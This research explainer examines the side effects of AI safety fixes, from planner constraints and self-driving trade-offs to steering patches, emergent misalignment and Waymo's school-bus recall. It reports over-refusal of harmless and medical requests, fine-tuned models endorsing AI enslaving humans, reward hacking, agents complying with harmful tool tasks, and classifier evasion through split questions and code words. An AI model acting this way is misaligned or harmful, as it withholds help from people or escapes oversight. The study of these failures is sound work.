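The condition $C$ that protects the files is "this file still exists or there is a copy of it on tape", with one instance for each file. The program must not add violations, but it does not have to repair any that existed before it started.

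Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint. If it finds a conflict, it can do one of four things:

- ignore the conflict, if the effect was already true at the start;
- make sure that the harmful effect will not occur, if it occurs only under certain conditions;
- take a further step that makes the effect harmless;
- drop the action and look for another.

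For a file that exists only on the disk, the first two don't apply, so the planner either copies the file to tape before deleting it or leaves it alone. Both are good replacements because the constraint describes the loss that matters, whereas a ban on the delete command would have let the program overwrite the file with zeros.

A weaker constraint, *restore*, requires the program to put things back when it has finished, for example by recompressing a file it had to open. Weld and Etzioni ranked *dont-disturb* constraints above the user's orders and *restore* constraints below them. They also noticed that cleaning up can make new messes. Wiping a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner has to check every clean-up action too, and then sweep the floor or catch the crumbs.

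The planner can account for the crumbs only because somebody wrote "drops crumbs" in its description of wiping. The method requires a list of everything each action changes. It also assumes that the program has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world in the meantime, and that actions have perfectly predictable effects. These assumptions are reasonable for files on one person's computer but fail for a car on a street. A developer who cannot predict what an opaque algorithm will do also cannot supply the required list of effects.

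Even where the assumptions hold, the constraints protect only what someone thought to include. If they cover document files but not email, the program may delete the email. The planner accepts any plan that achieves the goal within the constraints, rather than searching for the highest-scoring one. This means it isn't especially likely to exploit loopholes, but nothing prevents it from doing so.

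Weld and Etzioni acknowledged several other difficulties. Some tasks require some harm. Making an omelette uses up eggs, and a rule to use as few as possible might force the program to examine every possible plan. They had no efficient way to handle trade-offs in general. The second half of Asimov's law, on inaction, raised harder problems. A program with a duty to prevent harm might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking whether anyone was about to do something dangerous. It might also tidy away things that a person was still using.

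*Dont-disturb* constraints never conflict with one another, because a program that does nothing satisfies all of them. The pharmacy chatbot's rules about doses and emergencies clashed because one of them required it to act. Doing nothing is a safe fallback for a program that manages files, but for a vehicle in traffic, stopping and pulling over are actions with their own risks, as when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

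### A rule that protects pedestrians and costs lives

Lemley and Casey apply this problem to a court order that self-driving cars must not hit pedestrians. A car could comply by swerving into other vehicles. More probably, it would avoid surface streets altogether and use crowded freeways to eliminate a very small chance of killing a pedestrian. The order in effect gives infinite weight to preventing a pedestrian's death, which they think is acceptable only if there are no competing considerations, and there nearly always are.

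Suppose a car can take either of two routes, with the following expected deaths per billion trips. These numbers are invented.

| Route | Pedestrian deaths | Occupant deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A car that minimises total deaths takes route A, where two people die. If a hard rule forbids pedestrian deaths, the car takes route B instead, where no pedestrians die but the total rises to three. A report that counted only pedestrian deaths would show the rule as a complete success.

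If a weight $w$ replaces the hard rule, one pedestrian death counts as much as $w$ occupant deaths. Route A then counts as $w + 1$ occupant deaths and route B as 3, so the car takes route A as long as $w$ is less than 2. Some people would defend a larger weight because occupants chose to ride in the car and pedestrians did not. For them, route B may be the right choice even though more people die. Both the hard rule and the weight settle this trade-off, but only the weight requires someone to state how many occupants' lives a pedestrian's life is worth.

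The example makes the hard rule look more workable than it is, because no real route has a pedestrian risk of exactly zero. If route B has an expected 0.01 pedestrian deaths, both routes receive the same penalty, because an infinite penalty multiplied by any positive probability is infinite, and the rule cannot choose between them. A designer could rank routes by pedestrian risk first and use everything else only to break ties, but then a route with an expected 0.99 pedestrian deaths and 50 occupant deaths would rank above route A. The designer could instead treat any pedestrian risk below some threshold as zero, but choosing the threshold means deciding how much pedestrian risk to accept, which is the trade-off the hard rule was supposed to avoid.

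### A small risk added to every trip

Safety can also get worse overall when a patch works well in a rare situation and adds a tiny risk to ordinary ones. Take another set of invented numbers. A fleet makes 100 million trips, and on 1,000 of them somebody is lying in the road. The cars fail to stop in 5% of those cases, which gives 50 failures. Engineers make the detector more sensitive, and the fix prevents 45 of the 50. But the cars now sometimes brake hard for a shadow, and once in every million trips another vehicle hits them from behind. That adds 100 failures:

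$$50 - 45 + 100{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 105.$$

The failure rate in the rare situation has fallen from 5% to 0.5%, and the total number of failures has more than doubled. Let $N$ be the number of trips, $n$ the number of trips with the rare situation, $\Delta p$ the fall in the failure rate there, and $\varepsilon$ the new risk per trip. Counting all failures equally, the fix reduces the total only if

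$$\varepsilon < \frac{n}{N}\,\Delta p = \frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000} \times 0.045 = 0.00000045.$$

The constraint is a net benefit only if the new risk it creates stays below about one failure in 2.2 million trips. If the original situation were rarer, an even smaller side effect would cancel the benefit.

Running over someone lying in the road is usually much worse than a rear-end collision. The fix prevents 45 of the first and causes 100 of the second, so it is worth making if a rear-end collision does, on average, less than 45% as much harm as running someone over. With these numbers it may well be a good fix. But the engineers cannot tell from the failure rate in the rare situation, because that rate doesn't include the 100 new collisions or reflect their severity.

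### Forbidden variables

Some constraints forbid a system from using certain information. A court might order the maker of a tool that predicts reoffending to stop the tool from using race. Lemley and Casey point out that the algorithm may instead rely on other information that correlates with race. They don't object to every substitute. If members of a minority are arrested more often because they are poorer, an algorithm that uses poverty is relying on a factor that really matters, though one may still doubt whether courts should punish people for being poor. But if the algorithm uses the street where someone grew up in a segregated city, and the street matters only as a stand-in for race, the order has achieved little.

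The size of this substitution is easy to calculate for a simple model. Suppose a tool predicts rearrest by fitting

$$y = c + a\,x + b\,z,$$

where $z$ is 1 for members of a minority and 0 for everyone else, and $x$ is 1 for people who grew up in a certain district. If the developer deletes $z$ and fits the model again by least squares, the weight on the district becomes

$$a' = a + b\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,z)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}.$$

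The fraction measures how well the district predicts membership of the minority. In an invented example, 450 of 500 minority members grew up in the district, as did 50 of 500 other people. The original model gave minority members a risk 10 percentage points higher and gave the district no weight. The fraction is 0.8, so the new model adds 8 points for growing up in the district. The average gap between the two groups falls only from 10 points to 6.4.

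The change also harms people whose scores the original model did not raise. The 50 people outside the minority who grew up in the district now score 9 points higher than before. If the court notices and also forbids using the district, the next-best substitute may be a school or a former employer. Lemley and Casey observe that forbidding a system to consider race is much easier than forbidding it to consider anything that stands in for race.

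Removing a variable can also do harm when the remaining information doesn't replace it. Men commit many more crimes than women and are more likely to reoffend. Lemley and Casey argue that a pretrial risk tool that ignores sex discriminates against women because it groups them with higher-risk men. They cite an evaluation by DeMichele and colleagues of a tool used in Kentucky.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Among 1,000 defendants with identical records, 800 are men, of whom 30% would reoffend, and 200 are women, of whom 15% would. A tool that cannot use sex has to give all of them the same score:

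$$\frac{800 \times 0.30 + 200 \times 0.15}{1{,}000} = 0.27.$$

This overstates the women's risk by 12 percentage points and understates the men's by 3. If judges detain everyone with a score above 25%, they detain all 200 women, 170 of whom would not have reoffended. With a tool that used sex, they would have released all 200. If the cut-off is 28% instead, judges using the tool that ignores sex release everyone, including 800 men with a 30% risk. Whether the ban on using sex mainly affects women or men therefore depends on the cut-off, which the ban doesn't specify.

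There is still a case for such bans. Lemley and Casey acknowledge that a society may accept less accurate predictions in exchange for a clear stand against discrimination, and they expect courts to treat the use of sex in these scores as an obvious constitutional violation. The calculation shows the ban's drawbacks in this example, but not whether its benefits outweigh them.

### The theory of the second best

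Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out the economic theory of the second best in 1956. It applies when the best outcome requires several conditions to hold at once. If one of them cannot hold, the best outcome still available may require breaking some of the others too. Restoring one broken condition while another stays broken can therefore make matters worse.

The standard illustration is a monopoly that pollutes. Suppose that the $q$-th unit of some product is worth $10 - q$ to its buyer, costs 2 to make, and causes 4 of pollution damage that the maker doesn't pay for. A unit is worth making if its value exceeds 6, so the ideal output is 4 units. The monopolist ignores the pollution and chooses $q$ to maximise its profit,

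$$(10 - q)\,q - 2q = 8q - q^2,$$

which also gives 4 units. It restricts output to keep the price up, and by coincidence that exactly offsets its neglect of the pollution. If a regulator now breaks up the monopoly, competition pushes the price down to 2 and output rises to 8 units. The net benefit to society, $4q - q^2/2$, falls from 8 to 0. The regulator has corrected a genuine fault and wiped out the whole benefit of the industry.

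AI systems can have the same structure because their learned parts adapt to one another's faults. For instance, correcting the car's doubled pedestrian estimates exposed a braking threshold that was too high.

The theory applies to algorithms only where their faults interact. If a chatbot leaks addresses and also misspells the names of medicines, and the two harms add up independently, fixing the spelling makes it safer even if the leak remains. The theory also shows only that a partial repair can do damage, not how often it does, so a developer has reason to measure overall safety after a fix but not to presume that the fix failed. An economist who knows the costs in the example can calculate the best policy, but the developers of an opaque algorithm usually don't know which of its faults offset each other.

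Under the theory, the regulator can still end the monopoly. If it introduces competition and a pollution tax of 4 per unit together, output stays at the ideal 4 units. Similarly, the car's engineers can correct the estimates and lower the braking threshold in the same update, but only if they know that the two are connected.

### Penalties and exceptions

Many of these examples depend on a rule that is too blunt, and a designer can reply that better constraints would avoid the problem. For example, a car that counts a pedestrian's death as 1.5 occupant deaths stays on route A. Exceptions also help. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes how self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The developers kept the rule but later added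 the knowledge that a car could edge forward to startle the birds and then drive on, after which the cars no longer got stuck.

For side effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous, Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend adding a penalty to the existing system rather than redesigning its main objective, since a redesign can introduce new risks and needs exhaustive evaluation. They also describe a method that limits how much performance the system may give up to reduce side effects. If a car's fastest route takes 20 minutes and the designer allows 2 minutes of slack, the car takes whichever route of up to 22 minutes splashes the fewest pedestrians. It still completes the trip if every route has puddles, and it never takes a 40-minute detour to avoid splashing people. Because the method puts the task first, Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it unsuitable where a side effect could endanger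 people.

The designer has to choose the slack by weighing minutes against splashes and judging how much splashing people will tolerate, which may vary by city.

A better-chosen penalty also does nothing about harms that the score omits. In the subscription example, suppose the company replaces its ban on false statements with a penalty worth 20 customers. The two false claims now score 40 and 35, so the chatbot still sends people to the unanswered queue, which scores 50. To get the chatbot to offer the discount, the company has to penalize obstruction itself, which requires knowing that the first three replies work because they obstruct customers. A moderate penalty keeps the system from sacrificing too much to avoid the forbidden act, but it improves the replacement only if the score already counts the replacement's harm.

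The designer can also build the limit into the goal. A 2011 forum thread, *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, compares two businessmen who are taxed at half their income. One wants as much money as possible and treats the tax as an obstacle, so he finds a legal shelter. The other wants to pay because it helps his country, so he doesn't look for one. One commenter compares two designs for a machine that makes paperclips. The first machine is rewarded for every paperclip that exists but forbidden to make more than 10 a day, so it can still gain by getting something else to make more. The second is rewarded for each paperclip it makes, up to 10 a day, so it gains nothing from an eleventh. The commenter concedes that the second machine might still do drastic things to protect its future output, and another commenter points out that it might use unlimited resources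 to check that it had really made 10.

*What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2020) examines what a system that learns by trial and error would need to obey real laws. Most research on constraints deals with states to avoid, such as driving above 30 miles an hour, but many laws forbid *causing* a state. In the UK, a trading algorithm must not create or contribute to a disorderly market. If its developer penalises it whenever the market is disorderly, it is also penalised for disorder that others caused. It could then learn to stop trading at the first sign of trouble, and if many algorithms did so, the market might have no buyers left when they were most needed. To follow the law as written, the algorithm needs a model of what would have happened without its trades.

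Other laws depend on intent. US rules against spoofing forbid traders from placing orders they intend to cancel, so placing an order and then cancelling it may be legal or illegal, depending on what the trader intended. Ashton knew of no formal language that could express this kind of intent.

Arbital recommends listing what the system may do rather than what it may not. Designers then only have to find enough safe actions to make the system useful, instead of foreseeing every harmful one. A subscription chatbot that can send only approved replies cannot obstruct customers in new ways, but it also cannot help a customer whose problem nobody foresaw, such as someone trying to cancel the account of a parent who has died.

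## What side effects have experiments on language models measured?

Developers can also patch a model by changing its internal activations, and this can make the model refuse harmless requests, as refusal training can. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it does.

### Patches to a model's activations

Testing a repair requires a failure that the model really has, so the researchers first collected some. They put 15,314 prompts from public test sets to eight open models and used a classifier called WildGuard to pick out 6,380 harmful answers. A language model ranked these by how harmful they were, and the researchers then read the top 200 for each model and kept 50. About three-quarters of the resulting 400 verified failures concern weapons or cyberattacks.

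For each failure, the language model Mistral Large wrote 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen make the same harmful request in different words, in French or Spanish, or with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. Five keep the request's structure but ask for something harmless, and five use the request's alarming words in a harmless question. In an invented example, if the original asked how to poison a neighbour's dog, the harmless prompts might ask how to train a neighbour's dog or which houseplants poison dogs.

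Let $r$ be 1 if the model refuses a prompt and 0 if it does not. The two scores are

$$\text{correction} = \frac{100}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} r_i, \qquad \text{preservation} = \frac{100}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} (1 - r_j),$$

where the first sum covers the original prompt and its 19 harmful variants, and the second covers the 10 harmless neighbours. A perfect patch scores 100 on both. A model that refuses everything scores 100 on correction and 0 on preservation.

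The researchers tested four methods on one small model from each of four developers. All four methods push the model's activations in a direction associated with refusal. AST, the control, pushes equally hard on every prompt. CAST pushes only when the activations resemble those for known harmful prompts. AlphaSteer calculates a push that should shrink to nothing on harmless prompts, and AdaSteer adds a second push that counteracts refusal on them. The table also gives the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

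| Model and patch | Correction | Preservation | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no patch | 31.2 | 97.1 | |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 4B, no patch | 18.2 | 98.8 | |
| Gemma 4B, AST | 87.1 | 28.4 | −17.20 |
| Gemma 4B, AdaSteer | 87.6 | 86.7 | −4.00 |
| Mistral 7B, no patch | 32.2 | 99.2 | |
| Mistral 7B, AlphaSteer | 73.2 | 95.8 | −10.29 |

CAST barely reduced Llama 8B's general knowledge but lowered its preservation score by 26.3 points. That means the model refused roughly 146 of the test's 500 or so harmless neighbours, up from roughly 15. AST made Gemma 4B refuse more than 70% of its harmless neighbours. AdaSteer corrected the same model's failures equally well with far less damage, so most of AST's damage was avoidable.

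A developer who checked only the neighbours could also be misled. AlphaSteer lowered Mistral 7B's preservation score by 3.4 points but its MMLU score by more than 10 points.

Results on one model may not carry over to another. On Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model, AST kept preservation at 94.5, while AlphaSteer reduced it from 98.6 to 74.8. But AST corrected fewer failures, scoring 62.5 against AlphaSteer's 79.7.

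The harmless neighbours are deliberately hard cases, so CAST's 26.3-point loss doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary users would meet a new refusal. If such prompts made up one request in a thousand, the patch would add about 26 needless refusals per 100,000 requests. The loss also depends on which model writes the neighbours. When GPT-4o wrote them instead of Mistral Large, Llama 8B lost 37.6 points under CAST. In another respect the preservation score is too generous, because it counts only refusals, so a harmless question that gets a worse answer than before still counts as preserved.

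### When does a needless refusal do harm?

Refusing a harmless request usually makes a chatbot less useful but not less safe. If it won't explain how to kill a Python process, a programmer will look it up elsewhere. Refusals become dangerous when someone needs the information to avoid harm and may not get it in time from anyone else, as with some questions about medicines or a mental-health crisis.

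IatroBench, a benchmark Gringras published in 2026, scores medical replies separately for the harm of giving dangerous advice and the harm of withholding necessary help. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) describes the benchmark's motivating example, in which a model gave detailed guidance to a psychiatrist who asked how to reduce a medication dose safely. It gave a patient with the same clinical problem a generic referral, though it evidently had the knowledge to help.

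An ordinary AI grader missed most of this harm. It gave a score of zero for withheld help to 73% of the replies that a physician had rated as harmful. Agreement between the grader and the physician was 0.045, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who checked a safety patch with this kind of grader would therefore record many harmful refusals as harmless.

The evidence on safety constraints in crisis conversations is mixed. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, cites a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content. The review suggests that chatbots may have overcorrected towards caution, but a low figure at one point in time doesn't show that a patch lowered it. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review of 27 studies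 in mental healthcare, describes one study in which safety guardrails harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. But 21 of the 27 studies reported that chatbots were bad at detecting crises. A patch that makes a chatbot more sensitive to signs of crisis may well do more good than harm, especially if it changes what the chatbot says rather than ending the conversation.

Outright refusals of mental-health questions now seem rare. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused 10, Claude Fable 5 refused 3, and the other models refused none. Most of Opus 5's refusals were of questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care, where a refusal could matter. But the count covers only empty refusals, so it would not include the generic referral that the patient in IatroBench received.

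Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. *BioTIER* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 models that found a strong correlation between the two, but it also cites training on examples with written-out reasoning that reduced needless refusals without making the model less safe. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which asked models to screen biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%, respectively. Because these are two different models, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of a patch, but it shows that a system can refuse most of the toxins with far fewer needless refusals.

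### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects unrelated to the training data, as well as on prompts that resemble the original failure, where one would look first for side effects.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and did not mention them to the user. Afterwards GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave malicious advice to people who had asked harmless questions. On eight questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to human interests. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

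The researchers trained the model to do something bad, not to fix a safety problem, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that teaching a model to refuse bomb recipes will make it praise Nazis. But it does show that a developer cannot infer from the subject of the training data how widely the training will change the model's behavior.

The control experiments are more directly relevant to patches. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The researchers suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content. If so, two training sets that teach a model to produce the same outputs can have very different side effects.

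*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, reports a misalignment rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models. Stopping training early did not look like a promising remedy, because misalignment could not be neatly separated from coding performance. The researchers caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Most experiments of this kind also use at least partly synthetic training data.

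The misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning is partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that it was broad but uneven across questions. The model's activations on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This might help developers choose which questions to retest.

### Corrective training that fails in other contexts

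A developer may try to correct a misaligned model by training it further on good examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat replies. After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The rate of misaligned answers was ten times higher when the model was instructed to format its answers as Python strings, which made the prompt look more like the insecure-code data.

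The higher rate was only 0.41%, or about ten of 2,400 answers. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs. The corrective training left a small residual effect that the standard questions almost entirely failed to detect.

Diluting the bad data left a much larger gap between the misalignment rates with and without the Python instruction. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was 22.3%. A developer who relied on the standard questions alone would have concluded that dilution had solved the problem.

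Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting. This method adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour an appropriate response, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those 90 examples. Repeating the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs when the test left out the instruction. When the test included it, the model called itself Hitler almost every time.

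Other instructions also brought the persona back, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. How often this happened varied widely between training runs. A different inoculation instruction worked better, since the persona then returned only when the test instruction closely resembled it. The method can help, but its side effects depend on wording in ways a developer would struggle to foresee.

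In a related case from Anthropic's own training, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its training tasks are scored. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation substantially reduced the wider misalignment that followed, while further training on human feedback left the model misaligned in some contexts.

Safety training on chat can also fail when a model uses tools, which let it act by sending messages, deleting records or moving money. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) presented harmful requests once as plain chat and twice as tasks with tools available. The models refused 44% to 76% of the chat versions but often complied when the same requests were presented as tool tasks. A developer who patches a model to refuse harmful requests but tests it only in chat may leave the fix incomplete where the model can do the most damage.

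*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training is the wrong tool for agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. An instruction to delete a file may be fine from its owner and harmful from a stranger, and a model may not be able to tell from the text alone who has authority over the file. The paper reports that refusal training breaks agents before any threat appears and still leaves them exploitable. It recommends using controls outside the model to limit what an agent has permission to do.

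Cleaning the training data does not necessarily remove the problem either. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers removed the harmful actions from synthetic data before using it to train agents. The misalignment remained, possibly because the model that generated the data had left traces of it in the other actions. Every fine-tuned model in the study, including those trained on harmless data, also did worse on several safety benchmarks, though none scored lower on MMLU.

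### Editing a single fact

Some patches overwrite a single fact. Suppose a pharmacy chatbot gives the adult daily limit for paracetamol as 6 grams, and its developer edits this to 4 grams. The chatbot should then also give the limit as 8 tablets of 500 milligrams rather than 12, and its answers about ibuprofen should stay the same. Researchers call the changes that an edit causes, or should cause, in other facts "ripple effects".

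RippleEdits, a test set that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, checks both requirements on about 5,000 edits. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that three methods of editing a model's weights scored below 50% on facts associated with the edited one. Putting the new fact into the prompt worked better. In the paracetamol example, after a weight edit, the chatbot could state the 4-gram limit correctly but still tell a patient to take up to 12 tablets. A developer who asked only for the limit in grams would think the edit had worked.

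*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 of these edits on diffusion language models, a newer type that fills in missing words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Among the successful edits for which the comparison was possible, accuracy on logical consequences was 33% for one model (nine edits) and 50% for the other (eight edits). These samples are too small to estimate the true rates reliably, but the results suggest that the newer design has not removed the problem.

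Editing one fact in a model can also change other facts that should have stayed the same. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes changes to other facts about the same person or thing from changes to facts that seem unrelated but have similar internal representations. For example, editing someone's birthplace might change the profession the model gives for them, which a tester would probably think to check. The paper offers a measure of closeness between facts to help find the seemingly unrelated changes. It is computed directly from the model's activations, which is faster than computing gradient overlap.

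### Automated searches for better fixes

Some patches have worked well without large measured side effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of failure in small open models. These included deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injection, where a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document it is processing. For up to 48 hours, an agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks.

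The agents reduced all ten failures, and the best method for each also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the target behaviour in almost all of the open-ended test conversations. When an agent worked with just one benchmark, its improvements did not generalise, which suggests that a patch tuned to a single test is likely to be incomplete. The success against prompt injection is also some evidence against the claim in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that training cannot make an agent's actions safe, although better scores do not guarantee safety.

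In the main experiments, the researchers checked for side effects with a test of school mathematics, a test of following instructions, and MMLU. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original model's. This rule catches large losses but can miss moderate ones. If both intervals extended 3 points above and below the score, a drop of nearly 6 points could pass.

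The main experiments did not check for needless refusals. A patch with the effects that Canesse and colleagues measured for CAST on Llama 8B would have easily passed the MMLU check, even though it made the model refuse more than a quarter of the harmless prompts similar to those it targeted. This omission matters most for the jailbreak fixes, because there the agents combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the model's refusal direction.

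The experiments on larger models had stricter requirements. The agents had to reduce all ten failures together in two open models with 32 and 72 billion weights, and the researchers rejected methods that increased needless refusals or made the model more likely to recognise a test. The agents met both requirements. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with the added rule that no fix could significantly worsen any of the other failures. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

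These results are good evidence that developers can often avoid the side effects they measure. The agents in the main experiments scored roughly 150 methods for a typical failure and could discard any that did too much damage, whereas a developer who tries only one patch has no others to choose from. The agents could not detect damage that no test measured, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have harmed other capabilities.

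### The measured cost of filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original version used one classifier to screen what users typed and another to screen what the model wrote. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

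*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got around that version. Some split a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a computer program. Others had the model replace the names of chemicals with code words, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the question. The new version checks each answer together with its question. A first stage that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage, so a false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing rather than causing a refusal.

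In a trial, the new system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. That would be about 500 flags per million conversations, compared with 3,800 refusals at the older rate. The new system was also harder to defeat. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found one technique that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons. Anthropic therefore improved protection while reducing refusals, though it was measuring its own product.

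Some of the flagged conversations may have been real attempts to get help with a weapon, in which case 0.05% overstates the rate of needless refusals. But an average over all traffic can also hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose toxicologists account for 1,000 of a million conversations, and half of the 500 flagged conversations are theirs. The filter would then block a quarter of their conversations but only 0.05% of conversations overall.

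Refusals can be very concentrated in certain subjects. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), the model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on five of eight biomedical benchmarks. On two of them, the refusals clustered in basic science, such as anatomy and the way drugs act on receptors, so a medical student would encounter them far more often than the average user. The refusals may come from the model's training, a filter or both, and the researchers found no variable that fully explained which questions the model refused.

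## What happened when fixes were made to systems in public use?

In an experiment, researchers can give a model the same prompts before and after a patch, but outsiders can rarely do that with a product in public use. Most of what they know comes from failures that somebody filmed, reported or sued over. For a few products, the record is detailed enough to follow a change from its release to its repair.

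### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature caused no known trouble around stopped buses until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that release, the software in some cases classified a car that had stopped or slowed for a school bus as blocking it, and drove the car past the bus while its lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

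The hypothetical car with the doubled pedestrian estimates became more dangerous in the same way. Waymo's existing feature for priority vehicles now worked from different predictions, which may even have been more accurate on average.

This was a collateral change, because a new way of predicting intentions changed how the cars behaved around school buses. Waymo did not explain why it changed the predictions, so the August release may have been a general improvement rather than a patch for a known failure.

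The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, drove around the front of it near children who were getting off, and continued along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to a media report of the Atlanta incident. The agency had only that one report, but it judged earlier incidents likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025).

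Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events. On 30 October a company safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update stopped the cars from putting "get out of the way" ahead of "stay still for a school bus", in effect ranking two conflicting rules. It also included some other improvements to behaviour around school buses.

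The repair was complete eight weeks after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November. Waymo told NHTSA that it had linked 12 traffic citations to the fault over that period and that no collisions had resulted. The citations undercount the events, since the event on 22 September did not lead to one, but the fault was probably rare per mile driven.

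### The violations that came after the fix

The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it could keep its own count of violations by Waymo cars. They recorded 19 between the first day of school, 19 August, and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district's police had cited the company 20 times by 1 December, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. By mid-January the count was 24. The latest four violations were on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), all after Waymo had updated every car.

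The district had started complaining before then. On 5 November Waymo told it that software updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyers replied that five more violations had occurred since, and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still rolling it out when they happened and some of the cars may have been running the old software. The rollout cannot explain the violations in December and January.

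Waymo refused to suspend service. In early December it brought two cars to a district parking lot for four hours of tests with seven buses of different makes, which the district supplied. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo announced a recall at about the same time, but it involved no further repair for cars that Waymo owned and had already updated. Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

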